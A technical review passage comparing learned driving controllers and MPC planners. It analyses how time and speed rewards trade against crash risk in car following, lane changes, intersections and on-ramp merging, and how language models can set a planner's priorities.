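The intersection reward breaks even at an added crash risk of about 0.45 per cent per second saved, so those 0.8 seconds would justify an added risk of 0.36 per cent over the whole time spent behind the leader. If leaders made an emergency stop on one trip in a hundred, tailgating would add a risk of 1 per cent and lower the expected reward. A policy that estimated the risk correctly would therefore drop back, even though this reward penalises crashes far too lightly for a real car.

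Passing a slow leader saves about forty times as much time as tailgating it. Over 5 kilometres, a car that drives at 30 metres per second instead of following a leader at 25 saves 33 seconds. If a time reward makes a controller dangerous, we would expect to see the danger first in its lane changes.

A car that pulls in between two others needs a safe gap in front and behind. At 30 metres per second, that means 34 metres to the car ahead and, if the driver behind is a human with a one-second reaction time, 49 metres to the car behind. The gap between the two cars therefore has to be about 83 metres plus the length of the car pulling in. Gaps that long are rare in dense traffic, so a controller that saves time by not waiting for one leaves too little room in front, behind or both.

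An automated car that leaves too little room in front can hit the vehicle ahead, but it can also be hit from behind if it changes lanes too close to another vehicle. If it cuts in 10 metres ahead of that vehicle and traffic then slows, the driver behind may be unable to stop in time. The risk is greater when the car enters the lane at a lower speed. If it is 5 metres per second slower than the vehicle behind, that driver needs 7 metres of the gap to slow to the car's speed, even if the car doesn't brake. A crash record would list the automated car as the struck vehicle, although its own manoeuvre took away the other driver's room to stop. The labels "striking" and "struck" therefore don't establish which vehicle caused the crash.

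### Why a policy might still follow too closely

Since tailgating saves so little time, a time reward alone is a weak explanation for it. There are four candidate reasons why a learned policy might do it anyway:

- A speed reward pays while the gap is closing. Under Highway-Env's formula, with speeds of 20 to 30 metres per second, gaining 24 metres on a slower leader is worth as much as 2.4 seconds of driving at top speed. The car collects this before any crash, so discounting favours closing up.
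- The reward contains no term for headway. Two cars at the same speed, one 10 metres behind its leader and one 34 metres behind, then score exactly the same until something goes wrong.
- Simulated leaders seldom brake hard. If no leader in training brakes at more than 3 metres per second squared, a follower that can brake at 6 after half a second needs a gap of only 0.75 metres. A policy that keeps 2 metres has learned its training traffic correctly and will crash in ordinary traffic.
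- The collision signal is rare and late. A policy that crashes once in several thousand episodes gets few examples to learn from, and in each of them the mistake, closing up, came well before the penalty.

Experiments have tested some of these reasons more than others. Abouelazm and colleagues came closest to testing the missing headway term. They added a risk penalty that cut collisions by about two-fifths while the reward for progress stayed the same. But their experiment was at intersections, and the penalty covered vehicles in every direction. Studies of car following provide evidence on the other reasons, though mostly while investigating something else.

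### A follower trained on recorded traffic

An older experiment shows what a learned follower does when its reward includes a target headway but does not reward speed. *Safe, efficient, and comfortable velocity control based on reinforcement learning* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2020) used recordings of traffic on Interstate 80 near San Francisco from one afternoon in April 2005. The researchers extracted 1,341 stretches of more than 15 seconds in which one car followed another in the same lane. They used 938 for training and the rest for testing. In the simulation, the leader repeats its recorded motion exactly. The policy, trained with DDPG, sets the follower's acceleration every 0.1 seconds, up to 3 metres per second squared in either direction.

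The reward at each step is the unweighted sum of three terms:

$$r=F_{\text{TTC}}+F_{\text{headway}}+F_{\text{jerk}}$$

The term for time to collision (TTC) is $\log(\text{TTC}/4)$ when TTC is below 4 seconds, and zero otherwise. With natural logarithms, it is −0.69 at 2 seconds and −1.39 at 1 second, and it falls without limit as TTC approaches zero. Zhu and colleagues tried thresholds from 1 to 9 seconds and found little difference between them.

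The headway term comes from the human drivers. Zhu and colleagues fitted a lognormal curve, a bell shape with a longer tail on the right, to the headways in the recordings and used its height as the reward:

$$F_{\text{headway}}=\frac{1}{h\,\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}}\exp\!\left(-\frac{(\ln h-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),\qquad \mu=0.4226,\quad \sigma=0.4365$$

where $h$ is the headway in seconds. The curve peaks at 1.26 seconds, where the car earns about 0.65 points per step. At 2 seconds it earns 0.38, and at half a second only 0.07. The last term, $-\text{jerk}^2/3600$, is tiny in normal driving and reaches −1 only when the car switches from full acceleration to full braking within a single step.

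The headway term discourages steady tailgating, which the time-to-collision term misses. A car that stays half a second behind its leader at the same speed loses nearly nine-tenths of the headway reward at every step. Zhu and colleagues call this term "efficiency" because shorter headways let a road carry more cars, and it encourages a car 3 seconds behind its leader to catch up. Unlike a speed reward, it stops rewarding a shorter gap once the headway falls below 1.26 seconds.

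The discount factor is 0.9 per step, which makes the policy as short-sighted as the one trained with the speed-based town reward. Short-sightedness does less harm here because the reward immediately penalizes a short headway or a falling time to collision.

Even so, the policy had 447 collisions in 3,000 training episodes, about one in every seven. Nothing drives behind the controlled car in this simulation and the leader doesn't react to it, so in every collision the controlled car hit the leader from behind. Many of these crashes probably came from early episodes, before the policy had learned much, and from the random variation in its actions that training requires. But they happened without any speed reward or step penalty, which shows that a learned follower can hit the car in front even when its reward doesn't encourage haste.

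Zhu and colleagues then added a safety check. If the gap falls below

$$d_{\text{safe}}=v\cdot 1\,\text{s}+\frac{v^2-v_{\text{lead}}^2}{2\cdot 3}$$

the program overrides the policy and brakes at 3 metres per second squared. When the two cars are travelling at the same speed, the second part vanishes and the rule requires a headway of one second. This is the safe gap derived above for two cars with equal brakes. With the check in place during training and testing, there were no collisions in either. Training also went faster, and the reward levelled off after about 250 episodes.

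The check depends on its assumption about how hard the leader can brake. At 15 metres per second, it requires a gap of 15 metres. If the leader could brake at 4 metres per second squared and the follower at only 3, the follower would need 24 metres. Zhu and colleagues took the limit of 3 from the accelerations of the recorded followers. The leaders came from the same slow, congested traffic, so the test probably included few stops hard enough to reveal this problem. The policy and the check together also produced the zero collisions, and the test doesn't show how often the check was triggered.

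The comparison with human drivers and a planner used the 403 stretches of traffic held back for testing. The planner was an MPC cruise controller with a target headway of 1.2 seconds and penalties for jerk and differences in speed.

| | Learned policy with check | MPC cruise control | Human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average headway | 1.24 s | 1.23 s | 1.61 s |
| Average jerk | 0.63 m/s³ | 0.70 m/s³ | 1.73 m/s³ |
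| Computing time for all 403 tests | 20.7 s | 5,305.9 s | – |

On average, the learned policy followed more closely than the humans did, but its time to collision was low less often. It closed gaps more gently and avoided the headways below one second and above three seconds that appear in the human data. At 30 metres per second, a headway of 1.24 seconds would be 37 metres, slightly more than the 34 metres in the earlier example. So a controller can keep shorter gaps than people do and still leave enough room if it reacts faster.

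The comparison with the planner is less informative. Both controllers ended up close to the headway their designers had set, and Zhu and colleagues chose the planner's target to match what the policy had learned. The learned policy had better times to collision, but it was rewarded for them and had a safety check, whereas the planner's only rule about distance was to keep the gap above zero.

The planner also looked only one second ahead, which is too short for a car with gentle brakes. Braking at 3 metres per second squared, a car closing on its leader at 5 metres per second needs 1.7 seconds and 4.2 metres to match speeds. If the gap is 4 metres, a one-second plan still satisfies the constraint, although a collision is already unavoidable. Zhu and colleagues report that the solver sometimes found no feasible solution, which a short horizon can cause. The experiment is therefore evidence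 against this cruise controller more than against planners in general.

### When the car behind can't stop

A simulation with only the controlled car and a leader can't produce a crash in which the controlled car is hit from behind. Two studies from 2025 put the controlled car between a leader that brakes hard and a follower that may not be able to stop.

In Chen, Gong and Yang (2025), in *Advanced Longitudinal Control and Collision Avoidance for High-Risk Edge Cases*, the cars start about 18 metres apart and the leader brakes at roughly 7.5 metres per second squared. A policy trained with DDPG controls the middle car. A crash with either neighbour costs a large fixed amount, for example 3,000 points. At every step without a crash, the reward is

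$$r=C_3-\left(\frac{f_{\text{front}}}{A}+\frac{f_{\text{rear}}}{B}\right)$$

where $A$ and $B$ are the gaps ahead and behind after subtracting the length of the vehicles and a minimum distance, plus a small constant that prevents division by zero. There is no term for speed. If the neighbours are a fixed distance apart, the best position is the one where $A/B=\sqrt{f_{\text{front}}/f_{\text{rear}}}$. With equal weights the car should sit in the middle, and with a rear weight four times the front one it should keep twice as much room behind as ahead. (The paper's final formula for this position has the ratio upside down.)

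The comparison controller is a simple emergency brake that applies full braking when the time to collision with the car ahead drops below 1.4 seconds. This rule has a built-in delay, because the time to collision is infinite when the leader begins to brake. If the leader is 18 metres ahead and brakes at 7.5 metres per second squared, the time to collision takes 1.2 seconds to fall to 1.4 seconds, which has the same effect as a reaction time of 1.2 seconds. At 20 metres per second, the car travels 24 metres in that time, 6 metres more than the initial gap.

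Chen and colleagues tested both controllers with 400 combinations of braking by the leader and the follower, from 0 to 7.5 metres per second squared, and ran each combination 100 times. They measured success only in cases where the middle car had enough room to stop. The learned policy avoided a collision in 99 per cent of these cases and the emergency brake in 36.77 per cent. They counted any gap of less than 2 metres as a collision, so some of the failures were near misses.

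When the leader made an emergency stop, the emergency brake worked if the vehicle at the back was a car. If it was a truck with weaker brakes, the truck hit the car in front of it. Two scenarios in which a vehicle cut in ended the same way with the emergency brake, because a truck at the back couldn't stop in time. In the one where the truck cut in behind the learned car, the policy briefly accelerated towards a leader that was already braking, to open the gap behind, though the acceleration might look like haste to an engineer who saw nothing else. The policy then braked hard, and all the vehicles stopped without touching.

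Chen and colleagues also trained a version that received a fixed reward for every step without a crash, regardless of distance. It too learned to avoid collisions, and levelled off after about 400 episodes, compared with about 1,000 for the version with distance terms. They had deliberately made near-collisions a large part of training, and their discount factor of 0.99999 barely reduces the penalty for a crash a thousand steps away. Under those conditions, a policy can learn not to tailgate even if only collisions are penalized.

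This suggests that a missing headway term matters mainly when emergencies are rare in training or when discounting gives their consequences too little weight. Highway-Env's designers made a similar assumption when they left out a reward for distance. The evidence is limited because Chen and colleagues' reward gave the car no incentive to move forward. Adding a speed reward to the fixed version and varying how often the lead car brakes hard would be a much better test.

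### Braking less than fully

Wang, Sidorenko and Thunberg (2025), in *How to Brake?*, studied even tighter traffic. Three heavy vehicles drive at 18 to 22 metres per second, 5 to 10 metres apart, which is a headway of roughly a quarter to half a second. Zhu and colleagues note that German drivers can be fined for headways under 0.9 seconds. The vehicles warn each other by radio. When the leader makes an emergency stop, the middle vehicle can respond after 0.5 seconds and the last after 0.8 seconds.

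Braking as hard as possible, the obvious response for the middle vehicle, is the worst of the strategies tested in this set-up. The middle vehicle can brake at 7 metres per second squared and the other two only at 6. If it is travelling at 18 metres per second and the others at 20, full braking keeps its gap to the leader from shrinking by more than about 25 centimetres, but the vehicle behind would need 17 metres to stop and has at most 10. The middle vehicle therefore avoids hitting the leader but is certain to be hit from behind. Braking slightly less hard would use some of the spare room in front to give the vehicle behind more room to stop.

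Wang and colleagues measured the harm of each collision by the square of the difference in speed, adjusted for the vehicles' masses. Across 10,000 random situations, they compared full braking with the best constant braking rate, calculated from a formula, and with two hybrid controllers. Each hybrid simulates its learned policy, predicts the resulting harm, and switches to the constant rate if that would cause less harm.

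| Middle vehicle's strategy | Runs with a collision | Average harm |
|---|---|---|
| Full braking | 93.9% | 33.6 |
| Best constant braking | 85.2% | 9.9 |
| Hybrid with SAC | 59.0% | 5.7 |
| Hybrid with PPO | 59.7% | 5.6 |

The learned policies do better because they can change how hard they brake during the stop. Most runs still ended in a collision, since many collisions were probably unavoidable at these gaps. Even skilled braking can't prevent a crash at a headway of a quarter of a second, so the earlier choice of how closely to follow matters most.

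In a separate test of 5,000 runs, Wang and colleagues used a policy whose training they had deliberately stopped too soon. On its own, the policy crashed less often than the best constant braking (in 74.7 per cent of runs against 85.3 per cent) but caused more harm on average (12.2 against 9.9). Comparing collision rates alone would therefore have made it look safer.

The reward penalizes jerk, closeness to the vehicle in front or behind, and collisions according to their severity. It adds a bonus for stopping without a crash but has no time reward. Policies trained on it still left different gaps in front and behind. In one situation, with 5 metres in front and 9 behind, the PPO policy accelerated and then braked fully, which left more room behind. The SAC policy braked through most of the stop and left more room in front. The training algorithm, as well as the reward, can therefore affect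 which vehicle a car is more likely to hit.

### Who hit whom

One could test directly whether time rewards cause rear-end crashes by training the same policy with and without a time reward, running both versions in the same traffic, and counting crashes in which the policy's car hit another car separately from those in which it was hit. None of these studies does this. The three on car following don't use time rewards, and studies that do usually report a single collision rate.

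*LanguageMPC* (Sha, Mu and colleagues, 2023) comes close to the right comparison. It tests a learned controller, a planner, and a planner guided by a large language model in the same traffic. However, it reports collisions by road situation, not by type of crash, and doesn't give the learned controller's reward. Two details count slightly against the idea that haste causes crashes through tailgating. The learned controller had no collisions in the 25 lane-driving cases, which are the closest to ordinary car following. And the paper's example of haste is an overtaking manoeuvre, in which the learned car gets stuck behind a slower one and passes it on the right in the middle of an intersection. We would expect this from the arithmetic of saved time, though it is a single example.

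The claim that time rewards make learned cars hit the vehicle ahead is therefore an inference. Time rewards could have this effect, particularly if the policy rarely encounters hard braking in training, but there is little time to gain, and none of these studies has isolated the effect.

Crash reports from public roads record which vehicle hit the other. In the United States, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration has required companies since 2021 to report crashes involving automated driving systems, and California's Department of Motor Vehicles collects its own collision reports. In these reports, a human driver commonly runs into the back of an automated car that has stopped or is slowing down. Because the automated car is the one struck, these crashes don't support the claim that automated cars hit the car ahead through haste.

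The crash reports neither confirm nor refute the claim that rewards for speed cause rear-end crashes. They describe how the vehicles moved and the damage, but not whether a learned policy or a planner chose the speed, or what reward the policy was trained on. A car that is hit from behind may have braked for no good reason, cut in a few seconds earlier, or done nothing wrong. Companies also differ in their streets, speeds, sensors and software, all of which affect how often their cars crash. To isolate the effect of a reward, a company would have to run two versions of its software on the same roads, identical except for the time reward, and count crashes of each type per kilometre driven.

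## Five driving situations, one planner and four learned controllers

In 2023, Sha and colleagues tested an MPC planner and four learned controllers in simulation as baselines for LanguageMPC, their planner guided by a language model. Because all five faced the same kinds of traffic, the results can show whether the learned controllers drive faster and crash more than the planner. The tests used 25 difficult scenes in each of five situations: intersections with traffic lights, intersections without them, ordinary lanes, roundabouts, and roads where an obstacle suddenly appears. At the intersections, the car usually had to turn left and give way to oncoming traffic.

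Three of the learned controllers use DQN, PPO and SAC, respectively. The fourth uses approximate dynamic programming (ADP), which combines features of learning and planning. In its usual form, ADP uses a model of how vehicles move to train a network in advance to approximate the solution of a planning problem over a limited horizon. On the road, the network outputs an action without solving the problem again.

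In each run, the car had 200 seconds to reach the end of an ordinary lane, or the start of its exit lane at an intersection or roundabout. Sha and colleagues counted collisions separately from timeouts. Each cell below gives collisions, timeouts and the average time to arrive in seconds.

| Situation (25 scenes each) | MPC | DQN | PPO | SAC | ADP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intersection with lights | 2 / 4 / 17.7 | 6 / 0 / 14.3 | 7 / 0 / 11.8 | 6 / 0 / 11.7 | 6 / 0 / 14.1 |
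| Intersection without lights | 2 / 4 / 30.7 | 7 / 1 / 28.6 | 8 / 0 / 31.6 | 7 / 1 / 30.8 | 9 / 0 / 29.4 |
| Ordinary lane | 0 / 0 / 6.8 | 0 / 0 / 7.9 | 0 / 0 / 7.6 | 0 / 0 / 7.3 | 0 / 0 / 6.8 |
| Roundabout | 1 / 3 / 30.4 | 6 / 0 / 31.2 | 4 / 0 / 33.3 | 5 / 0 / 32.5 | 5 / 0 / 30.3 |
| Sudden obstacle | 8 / 4 / 17.3 | 10 / 2 / 18.3 | 10 / 1 / 16.8 | 7 / 2 / 17.5 | 11 / 0 / 16.9 |
| Total collisions / timeouts | 13 / 15 | 29 / 3 | 29 / 1 | 25 / 3 | 31 / 0 |

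### Crashing or never arriving

Over all 125 scenes, the planner failed 28 times and the learned controllers each failed 28 to 32 times, so their success rates were nearly equal. More than half of the planner's failures were timeouts, while about nine in ten or more of the learned controllers' failures were collisions. SAC also failed 28 times but crashed almost twice as often as the planner.

A timeout is usually the better outcome, but it isn't always harmless. A car that waits at the stop line for 200 seconds holds up the traffic behind it, and a car that stops in the middle of an intersection may be hit. The totals don't show where the planner's car was when its time ran out.

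One example in the paper suggests how the planner gets stuck. Its car was going straight through an intersection while another vehicle, which was turning left, waited for it to pass, as the rules required. The planner didn't take right of way into account, so it slowed down and steered to avoid the waiting vehicle. In dense traffic, a controller that gives way to everyone may never find an opening.

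Sha and colleagues also scored how hard nearby vehicles had to brake, counting only deceleration above 1 metre per second squared. At intersections without lights, the score was 4.3 for the planner and 4.7 to 6.1 for the learned controllers. At roundabouts the scores were much closer, and in the obstacle scenes the planner made others brake slightly harder than any learned controller did. Although the learned controllers crashed more often, they didn't consistently make nearby vehicles brake harder.

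ADP had the most collisions and no timeouts, although its usual objective resembles a planner's. The crashes might therefore be partly due to replacing the planner's repeated calculation with a trained network, whatever the objective. This is weak evidence, because Sha and colleagues name ADP but don't describe how they set it up.

### How much time the learned controllers saved

The learned controllers were clearly faster than the planner only at intersections with traffic lights, where they arrived 3.4 to 6 seconds earlier on average. At intersections without lights, two of them were one to two seconds faster than the planner and the other two were slightly slower. None was faster on ordinary lanes. At roundabouts, the fastest learned controller saved a tenth of a second, and the learned controllers had four to six collisions, compared with one for the planner.

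Even at the traffic lights, the time saved was small for the number of crashes. Four or five extra collisions in 25 scenes add 16 to 20 percentage points to the crash risk, or about 3 to 5 points for each second saved. Under the intersection reward examined earlier, saving a second offsets only 0.45 points of added crash risk. A policy that had learned that reward well wouldn't have crashed so often to save so little time. Either the reward in this experiment was more lenient about crashes, or many of the crashes were mistakes that lowered the controllers' own reward.

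Some of the time saved also came from slowing other drivers. Sha and colleagues measured how far below their maximum speed the surrounding vehicles drove. At the traffic lights, this shortfall was 18 to 34 per cent larger around the learned cars than around the planner's.

However, the average times leave out the timeouts. The planner's four 200-second timeouts alone would bring its average over 25 scenes to 32 seconds, well above the 17.7 seconds in the table. If we count each timeout as 200 seconds and assume that the reported average covers the planner's 19 successful runs, its average at the traffic lights rises to 49 seconds. The learned controllers had no timeouts there, so their averages stay at 12 to 14 seconds. Most of their advantage therefore comes from avoiding timeouts, and only a little from driving faster.

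A reward that penalises time may also fail to give the safer controller a higher score. Before discounting, the intersection reward subtracts as many points for a 200-second wait as for a collision. If we apply that reward to the results at the traffic lights, and ignore the few seconds before each crash, the planner averages about −2.3 points per run and the learned controllers −2.1 to −2.5. These scores are about equal, although the planner crashed only a third as often. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, the penalty for the whole wait is at most 1 point, and the planner scores higher.

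### When an obstacle appears without warning

The planner lost its safety advantage in the obstacle scenes. In the other 100 scenes it crashed 5 times, while the learned controllers crashed 18 to 20 times. In the 25 obstacle scenes it crashed 8 times, compared with 7 to 11 for the learned controllers. The planner also timed out 4 times, so it failed in nearly half of these scenes.

A forecast can't include an obstacle before the sensors detect it, but an MPC planner solves its problem again within a fraction of a second. At 10 metres per second, a car that brakes at 6 metres per second squared stops in about 8 metres, and a replanning delay of a tenth of a second adds only 1 metre. If the obstacle appears closer than that, the car can avoid it only by steering, and whether it does depends on the planner's cost function.

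The planner in this experiment follows a reference path, drawn as if there were no other traffic, and incurs a cost for departing from it. Its safety term is

$$C_{\text{safe}}=w_{\text{safe}}\sum_i\left(d_i-\hat d_i\right)^2$$

where $d_i$ is the distance to another vehicle and $\hat d_i$ the desired distance. (As printed, the term also penalises the car for being too far from other vehicles, so the program presumably applies it only when the gap is too short.)

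The penalty is finite even at contact. If the desired distance were 10 metres, for example, the penalty would be 25 times the weight $w_{\text{safe}}$ at a gap of 5 metres and 100 times the weight at a gap of zero, however hard the impact. If the weights on path and speed are high enough, the optimal plan can run into the obstacle. If the safety weight is much higher, the optimal plan may be to stop and stay there. One fixed set of weights could therefore cause collisions in some scenes and timeouts in others.

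A planner with a mild penalty for coming too close can trade safety for progress, much as a learned policy can. The ramp planner's penalty was large enough to rule this out.

Some of the obstacles may have been unavoidable, but probably not most of them. When a language model guided the same type of planner, the planner crashed in 3 of the 25 scenes. If both versions faced the same scenes, at least 5 of the unguided planner's 8 collisions were avoidable. Its settings therefore worked in some scenes and failed in others. The result is weaker evidence about planners that treat distance as a hard constraint or have a separate emergency manoeuvre.

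### What chance and tuning could explain

Each situation has only 25 scenes, so many of the differences in the table could be due to chance. If two controllers were equally likely to crash, a split at least as uneven as 2 collisions to 6 would occur about a quarter of the time. The totals are stronger evidence, because a gap as large as that between the planner's 13 collisions and SAC's 25 would occur by chance only about one time in twenty. A gap as large as 15 timeouts to 3 would occur by chance less than one time in a hundred.

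Sha and colleagues ran the baselines to show the value of their own system, so they had more reason to tune that system than the baselines. They gave the baseline planner one set of weights for all five situations. An engineer tuning the planner for performance would probably use different weights at a roundabout than on an open lane.

The results fit the reputation of learned controllers for crashing more often than planners. But the paper doesn't report the learned controllers' reward or the types of crash, so readers can't tell whether a time reward caused the crashes.

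### A language model sets the planner's priorities

LanguageMPC puts GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, in charge of the planner's settings. A program describes the traffic in words, including the lanes, the position and speed of each vehicle, and the relevant traffic rules. The language model then adjusts the planner in three ways:

- It decides which vehicles matter and predicts their paths, choosing for each from three curves along the nearest lanes. The program sets the data for all other vehicles to zero, so the planner ignores them.
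- It chooses a target action from a list of ranges for acceleration and steering. The planner takes the middle of the range as its target and incurs a cost for departing from it.
- It picks weights from a prepared set. These balance following the path, following the target action, driving smoothly and keeping a distance.

To make the car wait, the language model can set braking as the target action and give it a high weight. The planner then lets the car fall behind its reference path but still calculates the acceleration and steering, so the language model never controls the car directly.

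In a worked example, the car is turning left at 8 metres per second, with an oncoming vehicle 19.7 metres away. The language model can cross normally, wait or cross fast, and it chooses to wait. The menu of options includes a reminder that a left-turning vehicle must give way to oncoming traffic, although the paper presents this kind of decision as common sense. Part of the system's advantage at intersections may therefore come from a rule that the baselines lacked. A programmer could also write such a rule directly into a planner.

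The language model's guidance reduced the total number of collisions from 13 to 3 and the number of timeouts from 15 to 3.

| Situation | Collisions, MPC alone | Collisions, guided | Timeouts, MPC alone | Timeouts, guided | Time, MPC alone | Time, guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intersection with lights | 2 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 17.7 s | 25.7 s |
| Intersection without lights | 2 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 30.7 s | 42.2 s |
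| Ordinary lane | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6.8 s | 6.7 s |
| Roundabout | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 30.4 s | 31.9 s |
| Sudden obstacle | 8 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 17.3 s | 16.7 s |

The guided planner's average time at intersections is much higher, but it includes scenes in which the unguided planner crashed or never arrived. At the traffic lights, the guided planner completed all 25 scenes in an average of 25.7 seconds. It could have matched the unguided planner's time in the 19 scenes that both completed and still had that average, if it took an average of 51 seconds in the other six. When timeouts are counted as 200 seconds, the unguided planner averaged 49 seconds, so the guidance saved time overall.

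Sha and colleagues also tested parts of the guidance separately, in 50 scenes at roundabouts and at intersections without lights. The unguided planner had 3 collisions and 7 timeouts. When the language model chose only which vehicles to watch and where they would go, there were 3 collisions and 6 timeouts. When it chose only the weights and the target action, there were no collisions and 2 timeouts. Most of the benefit therefore came from changing the planner's priorities, although the numbers are small. At the intersections, the version with only the weights and target action took 44 seconds on average, compared with 30.7 for the unguided planner, so some of its safety may have come from waiting longer.

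GPT-3.5 took about 2.5 seconds to answer. The planner is designed to keep following the previous guidance in the meantime, which works when traffic changes slowly. In the left-turn example, the two vehicles were 19.7 metres apart and closing at 11.9 metres per second, so they would have met in 1.7 seconds. The previous guidance was to cross normally, steering slightly left and slowing down. On a real road, GPT-3.5's instruction to wait might have arrived too late.

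The delay also makes the result in the obstacle scenes harder to interpret. During the first 2.5 seconds after an obstacle appears, the language model can help only through settings it has already chosen. It may have chosen more cautious weights beforehand, or the scenes may have left enough time for it to respond.

### Later planners guided by language models

In *VLM-MPC*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2024) used a model that takes front-camera images and text as input. The model sets the planner's horizon and weights, the desired speed and the desired headway. The planner controls only acceleration and braking. They tested the system on 303 scenes from nuScenes, a collection of city driving recorded in Boston and Singapore.

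Their safety measure is post-encroachment time, the time between one road user leaving a spot and another reaching it. They treat values below 1 second as unsafe and report the lowest value in each of eight groups of scenes, sorted by rain, darkness and whether there was an intersection. The planner's value never fell below 1.10 seconds with fixed settings, but it fell as low as 1.03 seconds when the model chose the settings. The model's choices raised the lowest value in six groups and reduced it in two, both at intersections.

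When a language model chose the car's movements without a planner, the lowest value fell to 0.45 seconds. In these tests, adding the planner improved the language model's safety more than adding the language model improved the planner's. The fixed settings were also a stronger baseline than a single set of weights for every situation, because Long and colleagues had fitted them to recorded driving in similar conditions.

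In *LVLM-MPC Collaboration for Autonomous Driving*, Atsuta, Honda and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o on a crowded three-lane highway in Highway-Env. They told it that the passengers were in a hurry, which encouraged it to weave between lanes. They also told it to keep a safe distance when changing lanes.

With a simple controller that carried out the model's commands without checking distances, only 4 of 30 runs ended without a collision. The car often hit the vehicle ahead. The controller was under an instruction to hurry, so these crashes fit the claim that haste causes rear-end crashes. But Atsuta and colleagues didn't run the same controller without that instruction, and the controller's inability to plan around other vehicles may have been enough to cause the crashes.

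All 30 runs with the full system ended without a collision. The planner checks whether each requested lane change is feasible. If it isn't, the planner keeps to the limits of its current task while moving towards a position from which the change would be safe. If that takes too long, it gives up and tells the language model. Of 133 requested lane changes, the planner helped with 7 in this way and rejected 2.

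When Atsuta and colleagues then removed the instruction about safe distances, the language model requested 158 lane changes and the planner had to help with 52 of them, but there were still no collisions. They also tested a design they compare to LanguageMPC, in which the planner carries out requests without sending anything back. In that design, the share of lane changes that kept a safe distance fell from 94.8 to 74 per cent when the safety instruction was removed. A planner can therefore limit much of the risk from hasty requests, provided it can refuse or postpone them.

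The car also covered more distance on average when the planner could help as well as reject unsafe requests. When Atsuta and colleagues let it only reject them, it rejected 17 instead of 2. Thirty runs are too few to establish a low crash rate, since a system that crashes in one run out of ten has about a 4 per cent chance of completing 30 without a crash.

The delay remains a problem for these designs. Atsuta and colleagues paused the simulation while the language model worked on an answer, so their results don't include the effect of waiting. In Long and colleagues' tests, a small text-only model running locally answered in 1.5 seconds on average, and a local model that also read images took 3.4 seconds. GPT-4o, accessed over the internet, took about 10 seconds, during which a car travelling at 6.5 metres per second would cover 65 metres.

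## Merging from an on-ramp into dense traffic

Lubars and colleagues compared a learned controller with a planner at on-ramp merging, in a paper first published in 2020 and last revised in 2021. They ran each controller through 4,000 episodes per test, in traffic of different densities and speeds. The learned controller merged faster and gave a smoother ride, while the planner was safer and coped better with unfamiliar traffic. Unlike Sha and colleagues, they published their reward weights, so readers can use the results to check whether the reward made crashes worth risking for the learned controller.

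### Why the planner waits

The planner searches its graph of time against distance in steps of 0.3 seconds, so a 5-second plan has about 17 steps. With only five possible accelerations at each step, there would be about 760 billion possible plans. Such a search stays manageable because many plans pass through almost the same position at the same time and speed, and the program needs to keep only the lowest-cost plan from each such group. It extends the remaining plans by another step, adds the new costs, and repeats until it reaches the planning horizon.

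On this graph, a highway car travelling at a steady 7 metres per second is a sloping band, and the gap between two cars is the strip between their bands. All the cars move at about the same speed, so a gap too narrow for the merging car now will still be too narrow in five seconds.

If a highway driver slows from 7 to 5 metres per second while the car ahead stays at 7, the gap between them grows by 2 metres every second. A planner that forecasts from present speeds can use this gap once the driver starts slowing. But it can't predict that the driver will slow in response to the merging car, because its forecast ignores the merging car's own plan. The planner therefore assigns no benefit to edging forward to persuade a driver to make room.

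A fixed forecast can also be too optimistic. Kamran, Ren and Lauer (2021) point out in *High-level Decisions from a Safe Maneuver Catalog with Reinforcement Learning* that drivers may speed up to close a gap as well as slow down to open one. On this ramp, though, the planner erred toward caution. It had no crashes, but in heavy traffic it took 4.84 seconds longer on average to merge than the learned policy did.

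### How much risk the reward allowed

The learned policy, trained with DDPG, receives 10 points for merging and loses 10 for crashing. At every step it also loses 0.02 times the square of the jerk, plus a step penalty that adds up to 0.1 points per second. The 20-point difference between merging and crashing therefore equals the step penalty for 200 seconds of delay, twice the length of the longest possible episode.

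By the break-even formula, the 4.84 seconds that the policy saves are worth 0.484 points and justify an added crash risk of

$$\frac{0.1\times 4.84}{10+10}\approx 2.4\%$$

In heavy traffic the policy crashed in 0.225 per cent of its runs, or 9 times in 4,000. The reward would have tolerated about ten times as many crashes. (This arithmetic leaves out discounting, because Lubars and colleagues don't state the discount factor.)

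So the policy took much less risk than its reward allowed. The reward may still help explain why the last few crashes remained, since removing them would have raised the average score very little. The 9 crashes in 4,000 runs lowered it by only 0.045 points, less than the policy loses by waiting half a second.

The policy also scored higher than the planner on this reward, because it gained far more from the time it saved than it lost through crashes. In 444 merges, it crashed once and saved a total of 36 minutes. For the planner to score higher on time and crashes combined, a successful merge would have to be worth over 215 points more than a crash. If the reward for success stayed at 10, the collision penalty would have to exceed 205.

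The reward is even more lenient toward crashes when the alternative is never merging. A car that sits on the ramp for the full 100 seconds loses 10 points in step penalties, the same as the penalty for a collision. Suppose a successful attempt takes 20 seconds and a failed one ends in a crash after 10. Before the jerk term, a success then scores 8 points and a crash scores −11. If a timeout carries no further penalty, trying scores better on average than waiting if more than one attempt in 19 succeeds. Discounting would weaken this effect considerably, because with a factor of 0.99 per step, the penalties for the whole wait could never total more than 2 points.

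Comfort has a surprisingly high price too. With jerk in metres per second cubed, building up to a deceleration of 6 metres per second squared over one second costs

$$5\times 0.02\times 6^2=3.6\ \text{points}$$

Under this reward, hard braking carries the same penalty as 36 seconds of waiting, and it is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of a crash by more than 18 percentage points. Applying the brakes twice as quickly would double that penalty. The smoothness term can therefore justify far more crash risk in an emergency than the time term does in an ordinary merge. If a crash occurs on this ramp, the smoothness term might be the cause rather than the step penalty.

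### Traffic outside the training range

Lubars and colleagues also tested the policy in traffic with densities or speeds that were not in its training. It crashed in 21.2 per cent of episodes in one test (848 of 4,000) and 85.1 per cent in another (3,404 of 4,000). The planner still had no crashes.

The reward was the same throughout, so it can't by itself explain why the crash rate rose from under 1 per cent to 85 per cent. Nor could it have made these crashes worthwhile, so the policy was doing badly in the unfamiliar traffic even on the reward it was trained on. Compared with always merging, a crash rate of 85.1 per cent lowers the reward by 17 points per run, as much as 170 seconds of delay would, and no episode lasts longer than 100 seconds. A crash rate of 21.2 per cent lowers it as much as 42 seconds of delay would, and in heavy familiar traffic the policy had saved less than 5 seconds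 over the planner.

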